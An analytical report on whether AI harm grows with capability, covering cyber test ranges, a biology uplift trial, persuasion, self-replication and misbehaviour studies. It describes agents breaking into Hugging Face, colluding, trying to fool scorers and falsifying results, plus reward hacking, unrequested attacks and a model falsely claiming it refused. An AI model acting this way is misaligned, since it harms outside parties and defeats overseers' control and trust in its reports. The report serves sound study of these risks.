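The best data concern cyberattacks, largely because the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models, has run harder and harder tests since 2023. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the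 time.

Those exercises test single skills, but a real intrusion involves a sequence of dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates a person would need about 20 hours to finish. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

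Between Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview, the average number of steps completed grew by little more than a third, while the rate of completed takeovers rose from zero to three in ten. The advance looks solid but unremarkable when measured in steps, though it would have looked like a threshold to anyone who counted only takeovers.

How far a model gets in an attack also depends on how much computing its user pays for. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the 32-step network and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing used during an attempt added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. A measurement of what a model can do therefore applies only to the amount of computing used in the test.

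AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that the leading models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. A tenfold increase takes about 27 months at the slower rate and 16 at the faster one. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts, also found that progress had sped up, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 since 2024.

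The estimates are rough. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on their guesses for the rest. Only six tasks last eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 came close, so these tasks cannot measure how far the two models beat the earlier trend. On a plain graph of success rates, progress would now appear to level off because a model cannot score above 100%.

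These doubling times for hacking are close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated for software engineering tasks using data from METR, which suggests that hacking ability is largely a by-product of programming ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics have accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos can do, and that some pointed out that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, Mythos was less exceptional than Anthropic claimed, but the link with general capability looks stronger, because two companies' general-purpose models reached similar hacking ability.

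The most abrupt result came on 1 December 2026. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger security and no planted way in. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run (12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 compared with 42.6 hours and $429, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

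The size of the jump between two models depends on how hard the test is for them, so going from no successes to all successes on Zero Energy does not necessarily show a threshold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the same two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did on a graded series of challenges on real software and hardware. The newer model raised the success rate from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges.

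### From a test range to a defended network

AISI's simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-defended company's in some important ways. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. Zorz lists other differences. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, along with a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside.

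Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports. AISI calls the result a floor on the models' ability, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better tools, bigger budgets or a human guide could all take a model further. Nobody has measured which of these caveats matters most.

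The consultancy Booz Allen came closer to the missing condition by testing models against a network defended with intrusion-detection sensors. Only Claude Mythos reached the end. But The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the resulting ranking of models no longer held once some inexpensive software was added. Attackers may therefore be able to make up for a weaker model with better tools, which makes the damage somebody can do with a model depend less on its general capability.

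Developers respond to rising ability by setting capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber, its highest level, and AISI said its results support that rating. On OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that gets through has fallen from 41% to 8.5% even as the model's ability has risen, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success, unless OpenAI noticed the pattern and closed the account.

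Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anybody can download and modify it, so the developer's safeguards offer much less protection. In 2025, open-weight models lagged 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. AISI has since measured smaller gaps, though it cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Reports of real attacks have also risen. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. November's count was therefore more than six times the average for those months, which is not far from a tenfold increase, and it happened without AGI. Like the incident totals, this count does not measure severity, and the rise may partly reflect better reporting.

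These attacks also seem to have little to do with the original research that the Astra models did inside Zero Energy. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC said that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary criminals lack. The attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before. Harm can therefore rise steeply when an old ability becomes cheaper to use, even if nobody uses the new abilities that worry researchers most.

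### Biology

For biological weapons, the most useful measure is uplift, or how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a task over the tools they had before. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of uplift in 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that model the production of a virus. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

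Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This is compatible with AI cutting people's chances of success by about three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. Nine successes in total are too few to tell whether AI helped or hindered. If three more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 1.4.

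Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks proved much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore does not show that AI gives no help.

The AI group made more partial progress and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the team tracked. When the team pooled all five tasks after the trial, it estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A tenfold increase is far outside that range, so this is decent evidence against one for novices using mid-2025 models. The result doesn't cover trained biologists or later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. However, a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants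 did not have to do.

The trial also suggests why good scores on written biology tests may exaggerate the danger. Experts write those tests, and they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. Novices often can't, and the models frequently gave them incorrect information on one of the harder tasks. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used AI more did no better than those who used it less.

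Meanwhile, developers were treating some of the same models as potentially dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping people make biological and other weapons. In August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biological capability, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

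These judgements are consistent with the trial. Its interval reaches 2.62, so a danger cannot be excluded, and a cautious developer acts in that situation. But a company's announcement that a model has crossed a threshold, or may have, is weak evidence that the danger has suddenly increased, because the company set the threshold in advance and a model can cross it through steady improvement.

### Persuasion

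Earlier research suggested that persuasive ability would level off. Early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and those that faced professional debaters were less skilled at rhetoric. A 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared single political messages from language models of very different sizes. It found sharply diminishing returns to size, with the largest models only slightly more persuasive than much smaller ones. The models in that study are now old, and the messages could not respond to the reader.

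The results for conversation are different. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. Compared with a control group who chatted about something unrelated, ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 13.

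The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. In a later experiment, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI system that had beaten them. They improved to 9.7 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance, and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

That lead came largely from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words on average, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write at a human pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come less from superhuman insight into people than from delivering more information in the same conversation. If so, a more intelligent system might be little more persuasive in each conversation, because today's AI already writes about as much as people are willing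 to read. This inference is tentative, since Hackenburg and colleagues set out to compare AI with people, not weaker models with stronger ones.

The 13-point shift also could not grow tenfold, because the scale has only 100 points. A tenfold increase in harm from persuasion would have to come mostly from more conversations or more consequential requests. Both are possible. In a final experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, so its advantage extends beyond stated opinions. A fraudster could run thousands of such conversations at once. But the participants had signed up for a study, and people who receive unwanted messages can ignore them.

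### Self-replication

A model that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there would be much harder to switch off, so this ability matters for loss of control. AISI reported that success rates in controlled tests of simplified versions of the steps involved rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, a factor of at least twelve. It also judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

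Both statements could be true, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose replication took four independent stages and a model had a 60% chance of completing each. It would complete all four about 13% of the time, and less often if real companies checked customers' identities or watched for stolen data. With a 5% chance at each stage, it would succeed about six times in a million. A twelvefold improvement at each stage would therefore make full replication some 20,000 times as likely in this simplified setting, but still unlikely. Whether a model would try to copy itself without instructions is a separate question about its propensities.

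### Which shape each domain's data fit

In cybersecurity, AI's individual skills fit a pattern of steady growth, which has been exponential and has become faster since 2024. Complete attacks on any given network fit a threshold pattern, in which the network suddenly becomes vulnerable once AI reaches a certain level of ability. These findings are compatible because networks vary widely in how well they are defended. If the difficulty of breaking in were spread evenly across 1,000 networks, each equal gain in ability would make a similar number of additional networks vulnerable, and total harm could grow smoothly. If many organisations relied on the same software and defences, their networks would become vulnerable at similar levels of ability, and total harm could jump suddenly.

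Persuasion comes closest to levelling off, at least in how much a single conversation changes someone's opinions. The number of conversations has not yet reached a limit, although it eventually will because people's attention is finite. The skills required for self-replication have grown steeply, and success in the real world probably has an unknown threshold, because a model has to complete every stage.

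The biological data do not show whether the ability to cause harm grows steadily with general capability or jumps at a threshold. Hong and colleagues tested essentially one generation of models and found greater progress through the early stages without more completions, which researchers would expect either from slow, steady growth or from models just below a threshold. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would help to separate the two. If the estimated uplift at a typical task stayed near 1.4 with far more capable models, hands-on skill would probably be the limit, whereas a jump to five or ten would point to a threshold. The new trial would need more participants or easier tasks to detect the difference.

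## Whether more capable systems misbehave more or less often

A system that can cause harm may rarely do so. How often it does is its propensity, which can fall as its ability grows. A more capable model follows instructions more reliably and makes fewer mistakes, so its failures could become rarer even as each one does more damage.

> harm = number of uses × share of uses that go wrong × damage each time

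Suppose 7 in every 100 uses of a weak system go wrong and each failure costs $1,000, for a total of $7,000. Suppose a stronger system fails only once in 100 uses. If that failure also costs $1,000, the total harm falls to a seventh. For the total to rise tenfold, to $70,000, that one failure would have to cost seventy times as much as before. A tenfold increase from AGI would therefore require either that failures stay common or that the damage from each grows very quickly.

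### Damage to a simulated company's records

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured what models did to a database, whereas most safety tests grade what a model writes. Nine models worked on 20 customer-service and IT tasks in a simulated company, and a program compared the records before and after each run. The study counted a wrong result within the model's authority as an ordinary failure, and an irreversible change outside the task, such as deleting an unrelated record, as damage.

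The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, caused damage on 7 of the 20 tasks. Four of the more capable models (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) each caused damage on only one. It was the same task for all four, and it required the model to wait for a board's approval before changing the company's systems.

Khurdi warns that this does not prove capability makes models safer, because the models also differed in family and training. The results for the two Claude models are exploratory, since the preregistered plan excluded them from the main comparison.

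Counting tasks also leaves out how often a model does damage on each one. A model can do damage on fewer tasks without being safer on the tasks that remain. On the approval task, Opus 4.6 made the unauthorised change in 5 of 32 runs, while the much weaker Qwen3-32B made it in 1 of 16. Khurdi declines to rank the models by damage rate because they ran on different computing services, and the numbers are also small.

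No model caused damage on every run of any task. A tester who tried Opus 4.6 once on the approval task would miss the problem 84% of the time and would need about 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. One family of models made the forbidden change while stating that it had refused, so a grader who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal. As failures become rarer, short tests will miss them more often and may make a model look safer than it is.

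Advice to people in danger shows a similar pattern. For *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 requests for help from people whose options are limited by things like war or statelessness, and gave them to 15 language models. One of the 15 also scored all the replies from 1 to 5. The four weakest models scored about 2 on how safe their advice was to follow, and the best scored about 3. Among the stronger models, though, safety was barely related to other qualities of the advice. Claude Opus 4.8 scored much higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whether the person could act on its advice (3.63 against 2.92), but slightly lower on safety (2.86 against 2.95).

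### Attacks that nobody requested

The clearest evidence that more capable systems can misbehave more often comes from AISI tests, which The Next Web described in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, 4.6 times the rate of the older, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol (6.3%). OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity were off, so these are not the rates customers would see.

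The figures also mix propensity with ability, because they count completed attacks. If Sol started as many attacks as Astra but failed at most of them, the two models would have the same propensity. Even so, the comparison casts some doubt on the idea that better models simply behave better. Astra completed more attacks even though it resists jailbreaks much better than Sol, at least on OpenAI's own tests. Refusing a harmful request and staying within the limits of a harmless one seem to be separate behaviors, and training can improve one without improving the other.

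If the number of uses stays the same, the damage per failure needed for a tenfold increase in harm depends heavily on which of these trends continues.

| Change in how often failures happen | Damage per failure needed for ten times the harm |
|---|---|
| Falls to a seventh | 70 times |
| Falls by half | 20 times |
| Stays the same | 10 times |
| Rises 4.6 times | 2.2 times |

Neither study justifies choosing a row for AGI. Khurdi counted tasks on which models did any damage, while AISI counted runs in a setting where a serious attack was possible. Models may well become more careful with office records but also more likely to overstep on difficult cyber tasks.

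### Consistent errors and erratic ones

How much damage a failure does depends partly on whether a system goes wrong in the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same question at least 30 times. If the right answer is A and a model always answers B, its error is consistent, which statisticians call bias. If its answers are scattered, the error is erratic and they call it variance. Total error divides into the two:

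> error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake to 1 for a model whose mistakes follow no pattern.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open-weight Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more erratic its errors were. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held between long and short attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and more erratic errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

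Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Industrial accidents can kill a lot of people, but they are a different danger and call for different precautions. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 10% of the time. If its errors are random, taking the majority of three attempts cuts the rate to 2.8%. If the same 10% of questions always fool it, three attempts are no better than one. (Voting is no help if the first attempt has already deleted the only copy of a file.)

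The two kinds of failure also scale differently with the number of copies. A thousand copies of a model that make random mistakes hinder each other about as often as they help. But if the copies share a wrong goal, each can build on what the others have done, so the damage can grow much faster than the number of copies.

A rising share of erratic errors doesn't necessarily mean more of them. For example, a model with 40 units of total error, half of it erratic, has 20 units of erratic error and 20 of consistent error. A better model with 10 units of total error, 80% of it erratic, has 8 units of erratic error and 2 of consistent error, which is less of both. The experiments also used models from 2025, on tasks with known right answers and little to gain from acting outside them. In July 2026, newer models on much longer tasks behaved quite differently.

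### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two long accounts of the incident are a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For METR's report, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but METR took no payment.

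OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. Each task gives an agent a specific flaw in a piece of software to exploit. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Many tasks turned out to be impossible. On 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks found that it could leave messages in a shared internal service, and it asked other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Eventually, about 1,200 agents took part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

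Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they assumed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was running no such check. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and several others gave up their own chance of passing to collect information for the rest.

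The agents attacked Hugging Face as part of this effort, looking for records that might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working login credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. The next day, an agent found a way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers. The share of agents on the message board that took part rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%, and about 700 joined in total.

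OpenAI models ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Defense One (2026) reports that Hugging Face's engineers tried to investigate with OpenAI's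 tools, but the tools' safeguards against misuse blocked them, so the engineers used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

To find out why agents joined, METR examined 100 that did so during the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 mentioned getting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. OpenAI puts more weight on finding solutions, while METR thinks information about the scorer was the main motive. An AI system sorted the cases and the investigators had no time to check its work closely, so the counts are approximate.

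The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One justified it by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another declined to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone.

Agents also wrote a lot about fooling automated checks, but very little about deceiving people. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified command results, though every case METR found was a small and obvious test. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to search the transcripts, so METR could not rule out that the model missed or hid worse cases.

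### Why it happened

No model has solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, but according to OpenAI these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. This suggests that a model's rate of misbehaviour depends on its tasks and how long it works on them, so the same model could seem well behaved on short, solvable tasks and quite dangerous on long tasks it can't solve.

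OpenAI's training had also rewarded misbehaviour. In one training task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its interface had no way to do that. It took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. This is reward hacking, and rewarding it makes a model more likely to do it again. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds behaviour became more common over one of the training runs behind the internal model. So in at least one case, training meant to make a model more useful also made it misbehave more. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints reasoning from other OpenAI models that decided during training to fake a test result instead of doing the work.

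The internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. CyberScoop reports that it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents. This suggests that training, rather than size, was the cause. However, METR does not give the number of agents that OpenAI launched with each model, so we cannot calculate what share of each model's agents joined.

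The setup also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often its models would attack systems outside their task. It said the rate could be more than a hundred times lower with the instructions and software that customers get than with the sparse setup it uses for research models. This figure is preliminary and OpenAI's own, and "could" leaves room for a much smaller reduction. If it is even roughly right, how a company deploys a model can change its failure rate by far more than the 4.6-fold difference between Sol and Astra.

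Some of the behaviour does not require a leading model. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes an attempt to recreate the message board with small models, including a group of 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, half of which could not finish their tasks. Some agents posted on the board when a line in their configuration pointed to it. When the same line pointed to a read-only service, none of the 70 did. However, posting on a board is very different from breaking into a company.

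*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) divides the incident into five stages, in which an agent takes a shortcut to a better score, escapes its confinement, obtains usable access, keeps going long enough to act, and avoids detection until it has had an effect outside. A model's propensity to cheat matters most at the first stage, and its ability matters most at the others. For example, if a weak model takes the shortcut half the time and has a 50% chance of getting through each later stage, it causes a breach in about 3% of runs. If a stronger model takes the shortcut only a quarter of the time but has a 90% chance of getting through each later stage, it causes a breach in about 16% of runs, roughly five times as often as the weak model.

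### A preview of losing control, or poor supervision

In a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last. Defense One also quotes her warning that "another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory". On this reading, the break-in is a small version of a loss of control. The agents kept going after recognising they were outside their task, organised themselves without human permission, and experimented with falsifying their own records. More capable agents that behaved the same way could do much more harm.

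Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) reject this in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*. They argue that the agents were reward hacking, which researchers have documented even in robot vacuum cleaners. They say OpenAI should have expected trouble because it had trained its models to be persistent, removed many safeguards, and left the models running with inadequate supervision. They object to saying that the models "went rogue" because they think the models have no intentions and OpenAI bears full responsibility. They conclude that the incident does not support the idea that more capable models would probably destroy humanity.

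If poor supervision was the main cause of the break-in, a company that removes impossible tasks, stops rewarding cheating and watches its agents properly should see few such incidents, even as its models become more capable. If the break-in was a preview of how more capable agents will behave, better supervision would help less with each generation, because the agents would get better at evading it. We would also expect them to start hiding from people, and to keep misbehaving when there was no score to gain.

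So far, the evidence about causes mostly supports Hattiangadi and colleagues. The impossible tasks, the mistaken rewards and the customer setup, which had a hundredfold effect, are all things a developer can change. METR also did not report agents fighting to keep their access. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, some agents wrote that they would wait, and another told the board that its login no longer worked. However, AISI's comparison, made with the filters off, suggests that unrequested attacks became more common between two generations of models.

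But their conclusion about capability doesn't follow from the cause, because reward hacking explains why an agent does something without limiting how much damage the agent does. A vacuum cleaner that hacks its reward may leave a dirty floor, while agents with strong hacking skills hacked theirs and ended up on 41 of another company's servers. This is decent evidence for one part of the tenfold claim, that the same kind of failure becomes more damaging as ability grows. It is weaker evidence for loss of control, because nobody tested whether these agents would have resisted a serious attempt to stop them, and METR did not investigate whether they would have done anything worse.

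Reward hacking also doesn't explain everything the agents did. An agent that ended its own run to help the others lowered its own chance of a reward. OpenAI thinks the agents shared information because training had rewarded them for cooperating through an official tool, and they carried the habit over to an unofficial one. If so, the cause is still a training problem that a developer could fix. But 700 agents failed in the same way at the same time, and the harm from such failures can accumulate. A company that estimated its risk by testing one agent at a time would have missed this risk.

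Supervision is also less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI employs some of the people who know most about these systems, and it still took weeks to understand what its agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Ordinary carelessness may well explain all these incidents, but if it is common and the systems keep getting more capable, the damage it causes will grow.

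### Incidents among ordinary users

Laboratory tests can exaggerate misbehaviour by setting tasks that almost invite it. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, therefore analysed more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X. They looked mainly for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic. In some, coding agents bypassed protections against deleting files and destroyed important ones.

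The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing public interest seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. But like the totals in the incident databases, this figure is a count, not a rate, so heavier use of agents could explain much of the increase.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also counted behaviour that was only misaligned or only covert, because either could be a precursor of scheming, so not all of the 698 incidents are cases of scheming. They point out that laboratory experiments often show that a model can scheme when prompted, which does not show that it tends to.

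Intent is hardest to establish in the most severe cases. A deleted database looks the same whether the agent misread an instruction or deliberately worked around it. Hägele and colleagues needed at least 30 attempts at the same question to separate consistent errors from erratic ones, but a user who has lost a database has only one transcript. The worst incidents are also the rarest, so there are few similar cases to compare. And if an agent successfully conceals what it did, the user won't know there is anything to post about. Even at Hugging Face, where investigators could read the reasoning of more than a thousand agents, OpenAI and METR gave different accounts of what the agents were trying to do.

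## Turning a gain in capability into a number for expected harm

Scores on hacking tests and rates of misbehaviour don't measure harm. If a new model finds software flaws twice as well as the last one, losses from cybercrime might stay the same, double or rise tenfold, depending on who uses the model, how often and against whom. To estimate the change, risk analysts divide harm into factors, estimate each factor with and without the AI capability, multiply the factors in each case, and compare the results. Researchers have done this in most detail for biological attacks and cybercrime.

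### Multiplying the factors

For each way in which somebody could misuse AI, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply three quantities:

> expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. That makes 20 successes and $1 million in losses. Suppose AI then raises the number of attempts to 1,500, the success rate to 4% and the loss per success to $75,000. That makes 60 successes and $4.5 million in losses. The added harm is $3.5 million and the multiplier is 4.5, which is the product of the three increases (1.5 × 2 × 1.5).

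Anterola and colleagues care about the added harm, because they want a common standard for when AI companies must strengthen their safeguards. The tenfold claim is about the multiplier. The two measures can rank dangers differently, since multiplying a small harm by ten may add less harm than doubling a large one.

They also adjust the result for how people get access to the model. Access through a public service counts as 1, restricted access counts as less than 1, and an open-weight model may count as more than 1. The multiplier for a given capability therefore depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues chose the adjustments in their calculations as illustrations and did not measure them.

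In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), researchers led by the organisation SaferAI split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year, which gives four factors. They first estimate the four without AI. Then they choose an indicator of capability, such as the hardest task in a benchmark that a model can solve, and ask each expert for a range for each factor if attackers had a model that good. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results indicates how uncertain the total is.

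If only one of the four factors changes, it has to rise tenfold to multiply the risk by ten. If all four rise equally, each needs to rise only about 1.8 times, because 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 is slightly more than 10. AI could therefore multiply a risk by ten without doubling the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate or the damage they do. Errors compound in the same way, so an analyst who overestimates each factor by 30% will get a total almost three times too high.

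Unlike the other factors, the success rate also has a ceiling, at 100%. If attackers already succeed 80% of the time, even a perfect AI assistant could multiply their success rate by only 1.25. A tenfold increase in expected harm would then require the other three factors to grow eightfold in combination, for example by each doubling.

The starting probability of an attack succeeding limits how many times AI can multiply it, as a small pilot study shows. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group attacking a large company would successfully create and deploy malicious software. They told the experts to assume a 25% chance without AI, so the chance could at most quadruple. The experts put it at 30–35% with the models of the time (1.2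 to 1.4 times the baseline) and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks (1.6 to 2.6 times). Only seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed widely.

### Attacks by lone individuals

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies the approach only to epidemics started deliberately by an individual or a very small group. It leaves out states, larger organisations and other types of biological weapon. Righetti works at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy.

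His model has six inputs: how many people have various levels of training, what share of them would have the technical ability, what share would be stopped, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attempt is to cause an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. He estimated these from past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

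He then imagined AI systems that give competent help with planning and raise the share of science graduates who can complete a demanding laboratory task by 10 percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. He assumed that nobody adds new safeguards. The table shows 90% ranges in brackets, meaning the estimator sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

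| Quantity | Without the AI capabilities | With them | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to act | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) | 11 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 7 |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 7 |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers' medians | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) | 4 |

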